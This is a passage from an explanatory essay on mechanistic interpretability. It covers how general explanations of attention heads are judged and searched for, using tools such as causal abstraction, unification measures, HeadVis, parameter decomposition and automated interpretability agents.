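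Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the name task and an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task, because these models had not been trained.

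Linear maps, which include rotations, gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end. On the matching-pairs task, the variables were much easier to find with linear maps in the early layers than in the third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so a finding about where a network stores a variable can depend on the kind of map used.

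One remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is independent reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly, but they don't consider it a general solution, because small networks sometimes encode information non-linearly. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had partly learned the task. According to Geiger and colleagues, there is no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly. Linearity is therefore a good working assumption for now.

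Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes explanation trivial. They think a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. Suppose a child has solved the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the pairs in three steps, the same steps should work with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. A map tailored to the original examples gives no reason to expect this.

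One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports the reply, because the non-linear map failed when it was tested on different names from those used to fit it. In their other experiments, the maps generalised to unseen examples of the same kind, even in random networks, so testing on held-out examples is not enough. The new cases have to differ in a way that the fitting data didn't cover, and running the same procedure on an untrained network is a useful control.

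### Unification and relevant detail

If good explanations reach beyond the cases that produced them, broader ones should generally be better. The philosopher Michael Friedman defended a version of this idea in 1974, arguing that science improves understanding by reducing the number of separate facts people have to accept without explanation. For example, the kinetic theory of gases uses the motion of molecules to derive several laws that had seemed independent of each other.

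Philip Kitcher, who developed the idea in the 1980s, held that the best explanations use a few patterns of argument to derive many conclusions. The patterns also have to be *stringent*, meaning that they restrict what can fill their blanks. Without this requirement, "it happened because something made it happen" would count as unifying all of science. Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted maps fail this requirement because they amount to a blank that accepts anything. Copy suppression does much better, because its blank can hold "Mary", "love" or a random token only if the model is predicting that token and it appears earlier in the text.

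Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn unification into a quantity. They were responding to cases like the dispute over permutation networks, where researchers had two plausible explanations and no agreed way to choose. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, they compare the probability of all the observations together with what it would be if they were unrelated:

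log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

They call this *co-explanation* when it uses the actual observations, and *unification* when it is averaged over the observations that could have occurred.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one late head in ten lowers the right answer on the name task, and one in ten does so on repeated text. If the two behaviours have separate explanations, one head in a hundred should do both. If copy suppression causes both, the same heads should do both, which makes it one in ten. Finding a head that does both then gives copy suppression a score of log 10, or about 2.3, and the pair of separate explanations a score of 0.

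The score rewards connections between facts, but a convoluted explanation could also connect them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations to be *hard to vary*, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. In their version, no small edit should improve the balance between accuracy and complexity:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − complexity of E

Copy suppression may not yet be described at the right level of abstraction. Adding an exception for function words such as "of" would make the description fit the weights of head 10.7 better, but also make it longer. Whether the exception is worth adding depends on how one measures complexity. Explanations can rank differently by the number of things they refer to, by their length, and by the length of the shortest program that generates them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi name a clear definition of simplicity as an open problem.

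Philosophers who study mechanisms start from parts and activities instead of patterns of argument. In an influential 2000 paper, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver distinguish a *mechanism schema* from a *sketch*. A schema is an abstract description, such as "DNA is copied into RNA, which is translated into protein", that researchers know how to fill in with specific parts. A sketch has gaps that nobody can yet fill.

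By this standard, the Pizza's account of angle doubling is close to a schema, because researchers can fill in its neurons and phases. "Match an earlier case and carry over what followed" is still a sketch for concept-level induction heads, because nobody has traced how the heads find the match. The two descriptions can sound equally general, but researchers can use only the schema to work out what to look for in a new network.

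Craver and David Kaplan later argued that a mechanistic explanation needs the relevant details, those that make a difference to what it is meant to explain. In their view, adding more detail does not always improve an explanation. If head 10.7 would suppress "Mary" just as strongly with slightly different weights, the exact weights are irrelevant to the suppression. They could still matter to another question, such as why the head suppresses "prison" along with "prisons".

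On one view, the right level of description depends on its purpose. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a basic step or explain it by the opening of ion channels, and both descriptions are equally mechanistic. For networks, the best division may depend on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

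*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) explains how a description can be too exact or too broad. An exact description rarely applies to more than one case. A very broad one, such as the observation that the chess program AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position, is true but has too little detail to help anyone control the program or decide when to trust it.

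The purpose of a description determines what level of detail researchers need, but not whether the network has stable structure at that level. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose treating the level as a hypothesis. Someone who finds an important head would check whether the behaviour depends on a wider pattern of activity, and someone who finds a wider pattern would check whether a few heads account for it. The paper cites cases in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the heads that carried it out changed. In those cases, a list of heads would be the wrong level of description for an explanation meant to apply to more than one model.

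### Do past absorptions favour general explanations?

The history of circuit research suggests an argument for looking for general explanations:

1. Researchers have several times absorbed a narrow explanation into a broader one.
2. Current narrow explanations resemble the earlier ones.
3. So many of them are probably special cases of something broader.
4. A broader explanation predicts more than the narrow ones it absorbs.
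5. So researchers with a narrow explanation should look for a broader one.

The first premise is true, but few clean cases support it. Copy suppression is one, at least in GPT-2 Small, and the vector-set circuit for permutation networks is another, but only where the circuit is complete. The approximate theorem for modular addition reconciles the Clock and the Pizza more than it absorbs them.

The second premise is the weakest, because these cases are not a fair sample. Researchers usually don't publish failed attempts to connect two circuits, so the literature mostly contains successes. These show that a narrow explanation can be absorbed into a more general one, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. To estimate that, someone would have to list a set of narrow explanations in advance and follow them all, including those that stay narrow.

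Some broad explanations have also failed. Literal induction heads don't account for most learning from examples in the models tested so far, and position alone doesn't explain how models retrieve items from a list. These cases count against step 3, but less than they might seem to. When researchers split the broad claim about induction heads, they found token-level and concept-level heads, each of which still handles many tasks, rather than a separate circuit for each task. Splits like this are more a reason to distrust the first broad explanation than to stop looking for one.

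The fourth premise holds only for explanations that stay specific. "Improves calibration" is broader than copy suppression but predicts less about any given sentence. The approximate-coset description has the same weakness, since it fits almost any neuron that follows a wave. Both gain breadth by specifying less. The premise therefore needs something like Kitcher's stringency, under which a broader explanation predicts more if it still specifies what happens in each case it covers.

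With that condition added, the argument gives researchers a reason to try to generalise a narrow explanation, but not to assume that they will succeed. It also doesn't show that trying is more worthwhile than explaining another narrow task, which depends on the resources each would take, and the argument leaves those out.

### The cases a general explanation leaves out

Even a specific and well-tested general explanation may omit what matters most, as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A modern model's weights can take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Much of its complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation will omit these cases first, and they are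 often where a system does something dangerous.

In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, researchers at DeepMind worked for months to find a group of components that seemed to handle a task. But these components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

The usual measures do little to address this worry because they are averages. Copy suppression explains most of head 10.7's average effect on the model's predictions, but a rare sentence on which the head did something different would barely change the figure. Removing heads at random also missed the worst failures of the name-task circuit.

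Narrow explanations are no safer, however. An explanation of the name task yields no predictions about text outside it, and most unusual cases lie outside any given task. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. This level is more abstract, and a single pattern that stands for honesty could miss exceptions just as a circuit can. Williams and colleagues add that mechanistic research doesn't have to focus on the smallest parts, since mechanisms exist at many levels.

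Exceptions can also lead to a better general explanation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found two further retrieval mechanisms by studying lists on which the positional account fails. They could identify these failures because the account was precise. Geiger and colleagues make a related point about a network that gets one kind of pair wrong. A description that includes the error fits the network perfectly, but a simpler one that omits it lets researchers recognise it as an error.

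Safety requires an explanation that lists the inputs on which it might fail. The compact proofs for permutation networks come close, because researchers can see which inputs a proof leaves unverified. But those networks have few possible inputs. A language model has too many possible prompts to check one by one, so a similar guarantee would have to cover whole classes of prompts at once.

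## How can researchers search for a more general explanation?

McDougall and colleagues arrived at copy suppression by studying one head on ordinary web text, after earlier work had described that head's behaviour on names. Other researchers can start from a component instead of a task. The narrow behaviour may be one case of something broader, or the head may do several unrelated things that no single explanation covers.

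*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) gives an example of each from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Its tool, also called HeadVis, collects the passages where a head attends most strongly and shows where it attends in them. Earlier work had found that one early head measures the length of a line by attending from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also links the two tokens of a year ("1" and "776") and the pieces of long words. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so it probably does have three jobs.

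A different head had seemed to pick the answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, in dialogue and sentiment labelling as well as in quizzes. Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced of this explanation, because they have no description precise enough to check against every passage.

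Researchers can also miss where a behaviour stops when they read examples. In the passages, the line-length head appeared to handle all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in one fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Heads that depart from their average

Large models have thousands of attention heads, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to study. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measure how far a head's output departs from what the tokens alone would predict.

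They run the model on about two million tokens of web text. For each pair of common tokens s and t, they record W(s, t), the average attention that s gives to t when both are present. They also record μ(t), the average vector that the head reads from t. In a new text, the expected attention and output are

Â(s, t) = W(s, t) / Σ W(s, t′), summed over the tokens t′ in the text

expected output = Σ Â(s, t) μ(t)

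Suppose that "was" gives "October" 0.3 of its attention on average and "the" 0.1. If it can attend only to these two, the expected shares are 75% and 25%. The calculation ignores word order and everything else about the passage, so a large gap between the expected and the real output means that the head is responding to context. The gap has two parts:

actual − expected = Σ (A − Â) v + Σ Â (v − μ)

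A is the actual attention, and v is the vector the head actually reads from each token. The first part is large when the head attends to unexpected places, and the second is large when the tokens carry unusual information.

Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by this gap, without choosing a task. The top twenty included three induction heads, three name movers and two backup name movers. Most of the gap for the induction heads came from unexpected attention, while more of the gap for the name movers came from what the attended tokens contained. Of the other twelve heads, five move information about a token's position, four seem to move content such as the topic of a document, and three have no convincing explanation yet.

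The ranking misses heads that follow a fixed rule. Previous-token and duplicate-token heads came near the bottom because average statistics already capture what they do. The ranking therefore tends to find heads that retrieve information but not the earlier heads that label it for retrieval. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, is not in the top twenty either. The ranking averages a head's output over all contexts with the same current token before making the comparison, so departures that vary between contexts can cancel out.

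The same idea can produce function vectors. Adler and colleagues took each head's average output at the final colon of prompts with examples and subtracted its expected output at a colon. They selected the ten heads with the largest differences and added up those differences. Todd and colleagues' method instead selects heads by their causal effect on prompts with shuffled examples, and adds up the average outputs themselves. The table shows how often Gemma-2-2B gave the right answer on prompts without examples, for every combination of the two methods:

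| Task | Causal selection, average output | Causal selection, difference | Selection by difference, average output | Selection by difference, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capitals | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Languages | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Currencies | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Translation | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |
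| Average | 38% | 58% | 42% | 39% |

The two complete methods, in the first and last columns of figures, have almost the same average, but on capitals selection by difference scores 1% and causal selection scores 91%. Choosing heads causally and then subtracting their expected output gives the best average. In GPT-J, the two selections had more heads in common and worked about equally well.

Selection by difference needs only one run of the model per prompt and no shuffled examples, so it is a quick way to list candidate heads. But a head that departs far from the average may not affect the answer.

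### Reading attention through features

Once researchers have chosen a head, they need to know what it responds to. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write the vectors at two positions as sums of features. If the current position contains features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the earlier position contains features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the attention score is approximately

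score ≈ Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ)

Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the largest terms suggest why the head attends there.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. The pair of features for "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first group of heads and lowers it in the second. The pair for "red" and "banana" has the opposite effects. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in these heads' queries, the heads' attention changed and the model's answer switched from yes to no. They found no clear sign of the method one might expect, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question.

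The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Here, a feature for numbers spaced five apart interacted with the "5" or the "6". The explanation of how the model checks colours therefore became a candidate explanation of how it checks whether two things fit together, though two kinds of question are too few to show how far it extends.

Luger and colleagues applied the method to a head that helps with rhyme. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key contains one for a line break after that sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. The key still records what came before the attended position, so this is the same two-step induction circuit, but it matches a sound instead of an identical token.

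The feature pairs explain the score at one position, but the attention that position receives also depends on the scores at all the others. A researcher may therefore also have to explain why the other positions scored lower. A sparse autoencoder also never captures the whole vector, so part of the score can't be attributed to labeled features.

A clear result can still explain only part of what an attention head does. Luger and colleagues found a head that seems to attend between places that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each place five cities in one country, though one of the cities is in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. But many of the passages of ordinary text where the head was most active didn't clearly fit this rule, and some weren't about places.

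### Dividing the weights instead of the heads

If a mechanism spans several heads, studying any one of them will show only part of it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing a network's weights without regard to its heads or neurons. The pieces should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each piece should be as simple as possible. The method worked only on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute the method needs, made it less sensitive to its settings, and applied it to slightly larger models.

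A further version reached a real, though small, language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed one with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 Small. They write each weight matrix as a sum,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

where piece c reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c. A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token. Training then requires that the pieces that don't matter can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's predictions. It includes an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination.

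Without this requirement, the method could create a separate piece for every text and switch on only that one, which would reproduce the model's output without describing how the model works. Two pieces that cancel each other out would also look unimportant if researchers only removed them together. Giving the method up to eight times as many pieces did not increase the number it used.

The query weights of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, and so do the key weights, so a single piece can affect every head in the layer. The attention score becomes a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, much like the sum over pairs of features, except that the directions come from the weights.

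In one layer of the model, a single head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others attend there less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece whose interaction is strongest at short distances in several of these heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference. Previous-token attention in this model is therefore better described as a function of the layer than of one head. The same query piece also interacts with another key piece to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks, so a behaviour corresponds to a pair of pieces rather than to a single piece.

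Studying heads separately might still have found the mechanism in this example, because the strongest head is easy to recognise by itself. A month later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where a behaviour becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together.

The decomposition is also far from exact. On average, it uses 205 of about 10,000 active pieces at each token. Keeping only the pieces marked as important raises the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. The adversary can do much more damage by searching for pieces to remove. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are therefore essential.

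### Can automated agents do the explaining?

These methods produce more heads and pieces than people can examine, so researchers have begun to give the work to AI agents. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and let it design its own experiments. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments did about as well.

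Agreement with published work is weak evidence that an agent can do research. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly, it recited the name-task circuit from memory, including many of the head numbers. For a task about which object is in which box, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments. The published labels can also be wrong, as with the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M.

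To test whether the agent used its evidence at all, they mixed shuffled results into the real ones. Its accuracy on the name task fell substantially only when more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so the agent didn't rely on memory alone. Below that level, it may have relied on memory or recovered the real pattern despite the noise.

They also tried a score that doesn't require published explanations. If two heads have the same function, swapping their QK or OV circuits should hardly change the model's predictions. On all five tasks tested, the groups of heads in the published explanations scored higher than the agent's groups did on average. This score can show whether heads belong together, but not whether the description of the group is right.

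Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the memory problem by using 84 small networks trained to follow known programs. They tested an agent with four language models. The best result for assigning components to one of five roles was 79%, and the best for describing a network's whole task was 83%. Written descriptions of single components scored no higher than 0.59 out of 1.

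The agents were better at proposing explanations than at testing them. With GPT-5.4, the agent designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, without a prescribed procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. It still identified the task as often as the structured agent did, so a correct answer is weak evidence that an agent tested it.

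Good results on small networks also did not reliably carry over to a large one. In a Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers, the agent correctly explained eight of ten components when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only one when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the small networks. With Gemini, the agent often mistook signals that merely accompany the answer for causes of it.

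These scores are from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better. Both studies gave the agent one circuit at a time, so they didn't test whether it would notice that heads in two circuits follow the same rule.

### One head, step by step

In this invented example, two teams have studied the same attention head. In computer code, the head attends to an opening bracket and raises the logit of the closing one, and in novels it does the same with quotation marks. A search for a more general explanation could go as follows.

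1. Collect the narrow accounts. For each one, the researchers note which models and prompts the team used, where the head attends, what it writes, and any exceptions. They find that neither team tested marks inside other marks.

2. State a general rule that could be wrong. "The head handles punctuation" covers both accounts but doesn't predict where the head will attend. A better candidate is "the head attends to the most recent mark that is still open, and raises the logit of the token that closes it".

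3. Find inputs on which the explanations disagree. The head might have two separate habits, or it might use a shortcut and attend to the latest opening mark whether or not it is still open. All three possibilities fit what the teams saw, but they differ on new text:

| Text so far | Two separate habits | Shortcut | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[see Smith (2019) for details" | Attends to one of the brackets | Attends to "(" | Attends to "[" |
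| A web page with a bold tag still open | No prediction that it acts | Attends to the tag | Attends to the tag |

4. Test the predictions on new inputs, then on new models. The researchers decide in advance what would count as failure. Suppose that the head attends to "[" in 90% of the nested cases, and that its attention moves to "(" when they delete the ")" after 2019. That counts against the shortcut. If it also attends to open tags, the two habits are probably one. Swapping the head's input between code and prose would then test whether the same signal drives it in both, as in other transfer tests.

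In another model, the equivalent head will have a different number, so researchers select candidates using simple brackets and then test them on nested marks and tags. Public tools such as the website Neuronpedia make candidates easier to find. According to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), anyone can browse more than 36,000 heads from 37 models there. If only one family of models has such a head, the rule is general across texts but not across models.

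5. Measure how much of the head's behaviour the rule explains on ordinary text. As in the copy-suppression ablation, the researchers keep only the attention and output that the rule allows. If the restricted head keeps 60% of its effect but neighbouring heads keep 50% under the same restriction, the result means little.

6. Look for inputs where the rule fails. Some failures are things the head does that the rule doesn't predict. These appear in the passages where the restricted head differs most from the full one. If many of those passages contain dates, the head may have a second job.

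The rule can also fail by predicting an effect where the head does nothing. The measurement in step 5 misses these failures because restricting an inactive head changes nothing, so the researchers have to search for open marks on which the head is inactive. If they find that one such mark is the bracket in the sad face ":(", which never closes, the head may respond only to marks that the model predicts will close. The researchers need to test this new rule on new inputs, because they used the sad faces to form it.
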